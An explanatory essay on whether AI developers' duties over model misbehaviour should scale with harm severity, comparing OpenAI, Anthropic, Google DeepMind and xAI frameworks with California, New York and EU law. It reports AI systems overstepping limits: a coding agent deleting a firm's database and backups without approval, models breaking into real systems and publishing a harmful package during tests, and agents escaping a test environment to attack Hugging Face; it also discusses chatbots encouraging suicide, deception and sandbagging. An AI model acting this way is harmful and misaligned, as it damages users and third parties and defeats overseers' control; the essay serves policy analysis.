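# Should an AI developer's responsibility for model misbehaviour depend on how severe the harm is?

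## What a developer can be responsible for when a model misbehaves

AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), that train large general-purpose models. Their models sometimes lie, flatter, destroy data or break into computers although nobody wanted them to. The largest developers publish safety policies, and their strictest commitments cover cases where a model could cause mass death or enormous economic loss. The commitments are looser where a model misleads one person or damages one firm, and several laws now make a similar distinction. Whether a developer's responsibility should depend on severity is a question of ethics, law and engineering, and a series of lawsuits in 2026 has made it a practical question too.

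PocketOS, a small software company, used the coding agent Cursor, a program that let Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 carry out tasks on a computer. On 24 April 2026, the agent deleted the company's entire production database and its backups in a single call to the cloud provider Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that the agent had been working on a routine task and wiped the data to "fix" a problem, without human approval. The founder, Jer Crane, spent a whole day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and e-mails.

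Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared three months later. It reported that Claude models had reached the internet during tests of their hacking ability and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The company found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026). One model had put a harmful package into a public library of Python code, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour before automated scanners got it taken down (Willison, 2026). Because so many programmers download from that library, a slower scanner or a more popular package could have exposed thousands of machines. This was a near miss, an event that did limited harm but could have done far more under slightly different conditions.

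Whether Anthropic owed the same care against the deletion as against the package involves several issues. Most people's first answer is probably no, because one threatened many more people than the other, but that answer combines these issues and is hard to assess without separating them.

### Misbehaviour and misuse

Model misbehaviour is conduct by an AI model that its developer did not intend or would not endorse. Misuse is a person's deliberate use, for a harmful end, of a model that works as designed. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to draft ordinary business letters and then sends them to his victims, the model has worked as designed and the fraudster is mainly to blame. The deletion of PocketOS's database was not misuse, because nobody at the company wanted it.

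Other people can still share the fault when a model misbehaves. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that after the deletion, many users on X blamed PocketOS for giving critical work to a kind of tool known to depart from its instructions. Railway's system deleted backups along with the volume that held them. Crane blamed a whole industry for connecting agents to live systems before building the safeguards this needed. All of this may reduce Anthropic's share of the responsibility, but it doesn't make the event misuse, because being careless with a tool is different from deliberately using it to harm someone.

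A harder case is a chatbot that gives a troubled user the harmful answer he asked for. One lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT guided a teenager to suicide, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). By November 2026, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to users, and their claims included that the chatbot had coached people to kill themselves, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.

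Under the definition, such a case looks more like misbehaviour than misuse, even though the user made the request and the model complied. The definition depends on what the developer intended, which OpenAI sets out in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The October 2026 version says models should minimise harm and work out what people "intend and value" instead of following instructions literally, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. An answer that helps a teenager to harm himself fails that standard whoever asked for it. There is also no separate wrongdoer, since the person who made the request is the one harmed. The case is closer to misuse if the user worked deliberately to get round the safeguards, and how much closer depends on how easily the safeguards gave way.

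A weakness of the definition is that it lets the developer set the standard. A company that wanted a flattering model to keep customers could say that it intended the flattery. This is partly addressed by the words "or would not endorse", under which the company must also be willing to defend the model's conduct publicly.

### Four senses of responsibility

Calling a developer responsible for a failure can mean that it had a duty to prevent the failure, that it deserves blame afterwards, or that it is legally liable to pay, sometimes only if it was careless and sometimes regardless. It can also mean that the developer must report what happened and explain it to those affected, to regulators or to the public.

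One lawsuit raises all four kinds of responsibility. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, for roughly two and a half days. California sued in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to prevent the attack because it tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. The complaint blames an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety. The legal grounds are public nuisance and unfair competition, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* explains, and the state wants court-ordered changes, civil penalties and the surrender of profits.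 The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give detailed information about the full set of incidents.

No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the suit singled the company out for something every major laboratory had encountered.

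The 80 incidents show that severity can matter to a developer's duty to compensate but hardly at all to its duty to explain. If each person harmed could sue for compensation, a court would have to measure their losses, and OpenAI would owe nothing for an agent that slipped out of its test environment and touched nothing. An investigator, however, wants to know how an agent got out and why no monitor caught it, and the answers are about as useful whether the agent went on to reach a hospital or an empty server. It therefore makes sense for the state to ask about every incident, not only the attack that made the news.

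Lawmakers can also attach a severity test to reporting. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, describes a procedure in which staff rate the severity of each incident, investigate it, and then check whether the law requires a report. But lawmakers who add a severity test are deciding how much paperwork to demand, and the idea of owing an explanation does not itself require such a test.

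### Frontier safety frameworks

The duty to prevent is the one that developers have put most fully into writing, chiefly in frontier safety frameworks. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it then requires. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) finds four usual parts: the company sets out how its systems could lead to catastrophe, how it will measure their capabilities, which safeguards each level of capability calls for, and how it will make sure that it keeps to the policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is an example. Once a model reaches a level of capability labelled "High", OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, which there means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the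 "Critical" level the safeguards must be in place during development, and until OpenAI has worked out what they should be, it promises to halt. (OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).)

Readers easily confuse these frameworks with two other kinds of document that developers publish. A usage policy sets out what customers may not do with a model, so it deals with misuse. A behaviour specification, such as the Model Spec, describes how the model itself should act in any conversation, so it covers the lies and flattery that a frontier safety framework mostly leaves out. Failing to meet the specification has much weaker consequences, however. OpenAI acknowledged in October that its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Model Spec. That kind of shortfall does not keep a model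 off the market, whereas a shortfall in the safeguards for a "High" model is supposed to.

The Preparedness Framework does say that OpenAI's other safety work addresses many harms below its severity threshold. So the dispute is mostly about whether developers should make commitments on misbehaviour below such a threshold that are as binding as those above it, not whether they do anything about it.

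### Severity and what policies bundle with it

Severity is how bad a harm is if it happens, which is separate from how likely it is to happen. As Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international standard for safety work, defines risk in terms of both the probability and the severity of harm to people. Multiplying the probability of a harm by its size gives the expected harm, and risks with the same expected harm can differ enormously in severity. Suppose a fault costs 100,000 users $1,000 each every year, for a total of $100 million a year. A disaster that would cost $100 billion, with a one in a thousand chance of happening in a given year, has the same expected harm. Yet the disaster is a hundred million times as costly as any one user's loss, and a severity threshold (a level of harm above which special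 duties apply) would cover the disaster but not the fault.

The same example separates severity for one person from the number of people affected. Death is no less bad for someone who dies alone than for someone who dies among thousands. Policies usually define severity as a total, and they usually count it separately for each event. The Frontier Governance Framework, for instance, counts deaths and losses "arising from a single incident". Even a large number of deaths, if spread across separate conversations with a chatbot, might never count as an incident of the required size.

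Harms also differ in whether they can be reversed. PocketOS's customers could rebuild their bookings, with effort. A single suicide is irreversible but falls below the numerical threshold in OpenAI's framework, while a large financial loss may be well above the threshold and still be partly recoverable. Finally, harms differ in novelty, meaning what the model adds to the means people already had. Encouragement to self-harm is no less severe for having existed long before chatbots.

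The Preparedness Framework combines most of these. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if the risk meets five tests. The capability must have an identifiable causal path to severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe, as defined above. It must also be "net new", meaning that existing tools could not produce it at that scale, at that cost or for those users. Finally, it must be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or that no feasible measure can put it right.

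Since a risk has to pass every test, one that is severe but slow and repairable can be left off the list. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi could find no other technical explanation for why the framework excludes persuasion, a model's power to change people's beliefs. He worried that the rule would delay work on such risks until too late, although he saw some reason to treat a harm differently if people can deal with it after it starts. That seems right, but it is a reason to consider whether a harm can be repaired, and it doesn't support a threshold based on the number of deaths. Anyone arguing for a severity threshold needs to show that severity itself affects the developer's responsibility.

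### Foreseeable harm and actual harm

Everything so far could apply to either the harm a developer could have foreseen or the harm that followed. The Python package ran on 15 machines, but its foreseeable harm was far wider. PocketOS lost its data, but an agent with the same fault and access could have been managing a hospital's records. The size of the loss depended on which customer the agent was working for, which Anthropic did not choose. Philosophers call this influence of chance on blame moral luck.

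Foreseeability is in dispute in the California case. The state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", while OpenAI announced it as an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to the Associated Press. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also called it a "warning shot". These descriptions are compatible, because people can expect a kind of event that has never happened before. It is much easier to predict that a model skilled at hacking might get out of a weak enclosure than that hundreds of agents would join forces against Hugging Face in particular. OpenAI had also been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, as the California Attorney General points out. People can only plan for kinds of event, and if a developer's duty is defined in those terms, the state has the stronger argument,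 provided that its account of the missed signs holds up. OpenAI will also find it harder to describe another such attack as a surprise, because it has called this one a warning shot.

A developer's duty to prevent harm has to rest on what is foreseeable, because the actual harm is not yet known when the developer acts. Frontier safety frameworks are therefore based on what a model could do, while compensation is based on the harm it caused. A severity threshold will classify the same events differently depending on whether it measures foreseeable or actual harm.

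### Three positions

The simplest defence of current policy is that a developer has special duties only for harms above a severity threshold. These duties are to test for the relevant capabilities, install safeguards before release, and stop if it cannot install them. For less severe harms, the developer answers to ordinary law and its customers, like any other software company. On this view, Anthropic owed PocketOS roughly what the maker of any fallible tool owes its buyers, and owed much more when it tested models that might one day bring down critical networks.

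Graded responsibility is the view that a developer has some duty at every level of harm, and that the duty grows stricter as the harm becomes more severe. If a model deletes one firm's database, the developer might have to record the failure, look for its cause and tell other customers. If a model escapes onto the open internet, that might call for an outside investigation and a pause in similar tests.

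The remaining position is that developers have the same duties to test, monitor, repair and explain however severe the harm is. The reason may be that a person who suffers a small failure has the same claim to care as one who suffers a large failure, or that both failures may come from the same defect in the model. Equal duties need not mean equal spending or equal penalties.

A person can take different positions on different kinds of responsibility. They could consistently hold that a developer's duty to prevent misbehaviour should rise with the severity of the harm, while the duty to explain it stays the same. An argument that settles the question for one duty may not settle it for the other.

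## Where policies and laws set the line for severe harm

In a footnote to its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It explains there that it set this high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. OpenAI's other safety work addresses many lesser harms, but the framework sets no release conditions for them.

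### From a number of deaths to a decision about a model

OpenAI applies the figure indirectly. Its staff work out how a capability could lead to harm on that scale, then choose the level of capability at which the danger becomes meaningful. In cybersecurity, a model is "High" if it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, or automate the search for flaws that attackers could use in practice. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal. OpenAI also tracks biological and chemical capability, and a model's ability to speed up AI research.

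Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges from the results whether the model has reached a threshold. If it has, the group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. The number of deaths therefore matters mainly when OpenAI chooses which capabilities to track. After that, the decision depends on what the model can do and how good the safeguards are.

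Once a model is rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment (the model causing severe harm of its own accord) before the company uses it widely internally. One way to meet this requirement is to show that the model has given very few signs of deception or scheming. Ordinary lying can therefore count against a very capable model as evidence that it might cause severe harm, while the same lying would not delay the release of a less capable model under the framework.

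### The five tests and the removal of persuasion

OpenAI also used to track persuasion. In the first version of the framework, OpenAI (2023) graded models by the level of human persuasive skill they could provide at almost no cost. A "Medium" model was about as persuasive as a typical opinion article or a conversation with a random person. A "High" model matched "a country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. A "Critical" model could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest, which OpenAI called a powerful weapon for controlling nation states. The company would release only models that scored Medium or lower with safeguards in place, and continue developing only those that scored High or lower. The persuasion category also included its tests for deception and social engineering.

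OpenAI dropped its persuasion category in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would instead deal with persuasion through its Model Spec, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. The restrictions and investigations target customers' conduct, so only the Model Spec covers a model that manipulates people without being asked. The Model Spec's October 2026 version addresses this by making human agency one of five core values and telling models to help users make their own decisions, CNA reports. But it doesn't set a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI must hold a model back.

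OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria, and that many of these risks needed society-wide solutions. It did not say which of the five criteria persuasion failed, but going through them narrows down the possible reasons.

Persuasion looks plausible as a risk, since the 2023 version described how it could lead to manipulated elections and stolen secrets, though it did not estimate deaths. It is also measurable, because researchers can compare how much people change their minds or behaviour after talking to a model and after talking to a person. It is arguably net new as well, because OpenAI was worried in 2023 about cheap persuasion on a huge scale.

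The other two tests are harder to pass. A manipulated election may not cause deaths, injuries or economic damage on the scale that OpenAI counts as severe. The harm also isn't clearly instantaneous or irremediable, since persuasion campaigns usually take time and opponents can answer them.

But OpenAI's narrow definition of severity looks like a more important reason for leaving persuasion out than the slowness of persuasion. OpenAI keeps a second list, called Research Categories, for capabilities that don't meet the criteria for the first but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. That list includes nuclear and radiological capability and a model's tendency to underperform deliberately in tests. If speed were the only problem, OpenAI could have moved persuasion to the second list, but persuasion is on neither. The blogger thezvi accepted that many aspects of persuasion call for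 a response from society, but denied that this relieves the developer of responsibility.

Later evidence has made the exclusion harder to defend. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. This is above Medium on the 2023 scale, where Medium was the level of an ordinary person, but it is less clear whether it amounts to High. A national political figure has reach and a reputation as well as skill in conversation, and a donor who gives a little money hasn't seriously acted against his interests. Under the 2023 rules, however, OpenAI would have had to decide, and a High score would have blocked release until safeguards lowered it. The 2025 framework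 does not require that decision.

### The announced rewrite

OpenAI announced its rewrite of the framework on 18 August 2026. Axios reported that the company's models were by then approaching or reaching the critical levels in the existing version, which mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might be Critical in cybersecurity.

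OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by 18 November. Two weeks after announcing the rewrite, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was Critical, and it still referred readers to the April 2025 framework. In that framework, OpenAI said it expected to publish a further update before any of its models became Critical, and it promised to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI can argue that it kept the promise, because it paused part of its work on Astra in August and set out stronger safeguards when it classified the model. But it seems not to have published the update in time. That expectation was weaker than a promise, but it was meant for exactly this situation.

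Meanwhile, the company has changed its practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. OpenAI now believes it should train frontier models without live internet access. It monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools, and it requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards. A monitor that catches a model cheating on a task is useful regardless of how much damage the cheating would have done. If the rewritten framework includes these measures, its severity threshold may matter less during development than the current one does.

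### Other developers' thresholds

Most other developers have set no numerical threshold. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It comes closest to a figure when it discusses new chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19. The pandemic killed millions of people, roughly a thousand times the number of deaths in OpenAI's definition.

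Anthropic's threshold for misaligned models is also very high. It applies when a model has enough access and ability that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe irreversibly and substantially more likely. Anthropic recommends that all developers of such models make a strong case that the models will not do this, partly with evidence that they lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users. Lesser failures therefore matter as evidence, as they do for OpenAI. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such industry-wide recommendations alone. It does promise to publish reports describing its models' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall level of risk.

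For concerns short of catastrophe, Anthropic points to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. The Usage Policy governs customers, and the research doesn't oblige the company to fix what it finds. Anthropic also publishes a constitution for Claude, which has much the same role as OpenAI's Model Spec. But the Responsible Scaling Policy does not make release depend on how well a model follows the constitution in everyday conversation.

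A threshold without a number leaves more to judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It rewrote its whole policy that month and revised it four more times by July. One of those revisions changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

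The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to additional harm at "severe scale" but gives no figure for it. Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind includes harmful manipulation, which it defines as a model's ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 focuses on catastrophic outcomes from cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework influenced its own five tests.

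In August 2025, xAI, the maker of Grok, published a Risk Management Framework that was unusual because it made release depend partly on ordinary dishonesty. The company would deploy a model only if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a test that pressures models to contradict what they otherwise appear to believe. That limit is very lax, but it shows that a developer can make release depend on a less severe failure if it can measure that failure.

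### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, sets a much lower threshold than OpenAI's. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident.

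The harm must also come about in one of three ways. The model could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing these risks, but it does not prescribe particular safeguards or forbid the release of a dangerous model.

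SB 53 separately defines a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report to the state within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours. One kind of critical safety incident is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Two other kinds require only a single death or bodily injury, caused by loss of control over the model or by unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The fourth kind requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

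New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Legislators first set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, and later amended the act to follow California's definition. They kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

OpenAI has had to reconcile these laws with its own higher threshold. In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI adopts the legal threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation for managing the most serious risks. As written, the legal threshold is lower than the Preparedness Framework's by a factor of at least 40 for deaths and 200 for financial damage.

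In practice, the difference is much smaller. For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's second and third tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework repeat the company's definitions of High and Critical almost word for word, so the same models would cross the line whichever number of deaths applied. This makes sense for weapons, because a model that could help someone kill 50 people with a pathogen could probably help them kill thousands. The number matters more for accidents, where an agent's failure in one factory or hospital could kill dozens of people but not thousands.

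### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and it separately defines the events they must report. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to those models' most advanced capabilities and able to spread at scale. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The act doesn't set a minimum number of deaths for a risk to qualify.

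A "serious incident", by contrast, can involve one person. The term covers events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers of models with systemic risk must document and report such incidents, along with possible corrective measures. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the act, gives a developer ten days to make a first report after it learns that its model was involved in a death.

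The code also lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, alongside loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI therefore includes manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework, a year after dropping persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. However, OpenAI has not settled on capability levels for manipulation and calls its approach exploratory. It thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Its definition of manipulation centres on influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, so it is a poor fit for cases where a chatbot gradually talks one user into harming himself.

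### One suicide, 60 deaths and 3,000 deaths

Suppose a chatbot encourages a depressed user to kill himself, and he does. In a second case, an AI agent breaks into a chemical plant's control system against its instructions, causing a leak that kills 60 people. In a third, an agent attacks a power grid in winter, also against its instructions, and 3,000 people die. The table shows which duties apply in each case. The entries for company policies and legal definitions of risk hold if the developer could have foreseen that kind of event, and the entries for incident rules hold once the event has happened.

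| Policy or law | Threshold | One suicide | 60 deaths | 3,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None | None from the number alone | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion, in a single incident | None | No release until the risk is acceptable | No release until the risk is acceptable |
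| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Plain meaning of "catastrophic"; COVID-19 scale for new weapons | None | Probably none | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | "Severe scale", without a number | None | Unclear | Probably safeguards before release |
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion, in a single incident of a listed kind | None | Published framework must cover it | Published framework must cover it |
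| SB 53, critical safety incident | A catastrophic risk come true; some lesser events | Probably none | Report within 15 days | Report within 15 days |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Follows SB 53 | Probably none | Framework; report within 72 hours | Framework; report within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Significant impact that can spread at scale | Only as part of a wider pattern | Probably assess and reduce | Assess and reduce |
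| EU AI Act, serious incident | One death | Report within ten days, under the code | Report | Report |

Only the European rule on incidents clearly covers the suicide, and a developer could still dispute whether its chatbot led to the death. In California, the victim's family might argue that a chatbot which ignores its training is out of control. But OpenAI takes loss of control to mean that people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and a company that can retrain or withdraw the chatbot would say it has control. The family may be able to sue under liability law either way.

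The 60 deaths fall between the legal threshold and OpenAI's voluntary one. But an agent that can break into a chemical plant may well already rate High in cybersecurity, in which case the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for that reason.

The result changes if the plant's owner had given the agent access and the agent made a mistake, as happened with PocketOS's database. An agent needs no special hacking skill for that, so it might not reach any level that OpenAI tracks. California's definition might not apply either, because a mistake by an agent with permitted access isn't a cyberattack, would be hard to call murder or assault, and may not count as evading anyone's control. The same would be true if the mistake killed 3,000 people. For accidents like this, how the harm happens can matter more than how many people die, and European developers' duty to report is the only duty in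 the table that clearly still applies.

Deaths can also accumulate one at a time. If 3,000 users killed themselves after separate conversations with the same chatbot, the total would reach OpenAI's figure for severe harm, and its Preparedness Framework does not require the deaths to come from a single incident. But OpenAI tracks no capability that would lead it to test for this risk. California's threshold would not be met, because no single incident would have killed more than 50 people. Under the European rules, the developer would have to report each death in which it learned its model was involved, and the pattern might then qualify as a systemic risk because of the model's reach.

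## Why developers draw the line at severe harm

A developer that defends a severity threshold has to explain why 3,000 deaths in one attack should create stricter obligations for it than 3,000 deaths after separate conversations. No developer appears to have published a complete answer, but company policies and essays contain parts of one, and independent researchers have supplied others.

### Catastrophe allows no second attempt

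A developer can retrain a chatbot that flatters its users and give next month's users a better one, but retraining an agent that has disabled a country's power grid in winter doesn't help the people who froze.

Paul Christiano, who works on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend), defined this contrast precisely in *Low-stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions. They care only about its average behaviour over a period much longer than its developer needs to collect new data and retrain it. The definition excludes systems that could quickly corrupt their own training or take control from people, because the developer might never be able to correct them.

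Suppose a model makes T decisions in a row. Let ρ be the largest loss any one decision can cause, and let k be roughly the number of decisions the model makes before its developer can retrain it on the results. Christiano's goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a model that always acted as intended, within a constant multiple of ρk√T. The average loss per decision would then stay within the same multiple of ρk/√T, which shrinks as T grows. For example, suppose a bad answer costs at most $1, the developer retrains after every 100 answers, and the constant is one. The limit on the average loss is $1 per answer over the first 10,000 answers, which is no lower than the most a bad answer can cost, but it falls to one cent over the first 100 million.

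The same formula gives no useful guarantee when ρ is $100 billion, because one decision can then do more damage than all the model's good decisions could make up for. Christiano therefore divides alignment roughly into low-stakes alignment and handling catastrophes. Even for low stakes, he can prove his guarantee only for a simple class of learning problems, though he expects something similar for neural networks. The guarantee also assumes that the developer can tell good decisions from bad ones.

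Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind use similar reasoning in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They consider only harms large enough to damage humanity significantly, since "we cannot wait to observe them happening in the wild". They leave out mistakes, where a model causes harm without realising it, because they think standard safety engineering can deal with those. For example, they suggest releasing systems in stages and using "shields" that check whether an action is safe.

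OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes the positive case for learning from failures. It defends iterative deployment, which means releasing systems step by step, watching how people use them, and improving the safeguards. OpenAI used to expect a sudden leap to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most intellectual work. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, so it thinks the best way to make the next one safe is to study the current one. About two years after opening access to its early models in 2020, OpenAI reported in *Language model safety and misuse* that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most.

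OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model that had misbehaved in ways its tests had missed, improved the tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. It also accepts that there is a limit to learning by release, because some future models may pose risks that outweigh their benefits. It says it might test such models in secure settings or restrict them to trusted users. A severity threshold is one way to mark that limit.

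The problem with relying on correction is that it comes after people have been harmed. Retraining a chatbot does nothing for a user who has already killed himself. By Christiano's definition, that user's conversation was never low-stakes, because people care a great deal about a single death. His account supports drawing the line far below thousands of deaths, at about the point where a few decisions can cause harm that people cannot repair or easily absorb. Most of the disputed cases, including the suicide and the 60 deaths at the chemical plant, fall between that line and OpenAI's.

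Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, collected other objections to iterative deployment. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". That is too harsh for failures that users can easily reverse, but it fits irreversible ones. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative pointed out that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each changes little. If a new model differs greatly from the last, earlier releases have taught its developer less about it. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, worried that the company was putting the burden of proof on anyone who urged caution, so that it would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent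 danger.

Correction also depends on somebody noticing the failure. PocketOS knew at once that its database was gone, but a user may enjoy a chatbot's flattery and give the chatbot a good rating. In Christiano's formula, an unrecorded failure makes k very large, because the developer keeps running the model without the data needed to correct it. Christiano also warns that a world of low-stakes decisions can still go badly wrong through thousands of small changes that people do not understand. The argument that developers get a second attempt therefore depends on how well they monitor their models and whether they are willing to act on what they find.

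### Attention is limited

OpenAI set its threshold high to keep attention on the worst risks, and presented the 2025 revision as a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". Anthropic likewise wants its Responsible Scaling Policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most rather than expand to cover every obligation. This concern is reasonable, because if staff had to certify before each release that a model never flattered, defamed or misinformed anyone, they might treat the biological weapons tests as routine paperwork.

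Outside accounts suggest that time and resources for safety have been short at OpenAI. The analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* claims that the company has rushed tests in the past to avoid delaying a release. According to Nolan, half a dozen people familiar with the company's team on long-term risks said that OpenAI never gave the team the 20% of computing power it had promised.

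But companies partly choose their safety budgets. A company that gives its safety staff too little computing power can't treat the shortage as beyond its control when it explains why some failures get no commitment. Large developers also run more than one safety programme already. OpenAI keeps its Frontier Governance Framework, which has a much lower threshold, alongside the Preparedness Framework. One of Anthropic's system cards, the reports in which it publishes test results for a model, has sections on child safety, suicide and self-harm, and disordered eating, as well as on hacking ability. The company evidently has people who can test for these things, but it hasn't made its release decisions depend on the results in the way it has for catastrophic risks.

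The argument is stronger where the two programmes need the same people. An expert on pathogens is unlikely to be the right person to test for flattery, so a company loses little by employing someone else to do that. But specialists in why models deceive are useful for both programmes, and a company's leaders can read only so many reports before a launch. These limits are a reason to decide in advance which work comes first when the two conflict, but a weaker reason to make no commitment about less severe harms.

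### Lesser harms may have other guardians

One argument for drawing the line at severe harm is that a voluntary commitment is most valuable where nobody else gives the developer a reason to prevent the harm. Ordinary failures can already cost a developer money. A firm that loses its data can sue or move to a rival's agent, and a regulator can fine a company that misleads consumers. A developer that expects those costs has a reason to prevent the failures whatever its safety policy says. After a large enough catastrophe, however, the developer may be unable to pay its victims, and there may be no functioning market in which customers could punish it.

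A developer's financial incentive to prevent a harm depends on how much it expects to pay if the harm occurs. That amount is the smaller of the harm's cost and the most the developer can pay, multiplied by the chance that victims, regulators or customers make it pay. If a company worth $50 billion causes $1 trillion in damage, it bears at most 5% of the cost, even if a court is certain to find against it. The same company can easily cover a $100,000 loss, so its expected cost depends on the chance that it is made to pay.

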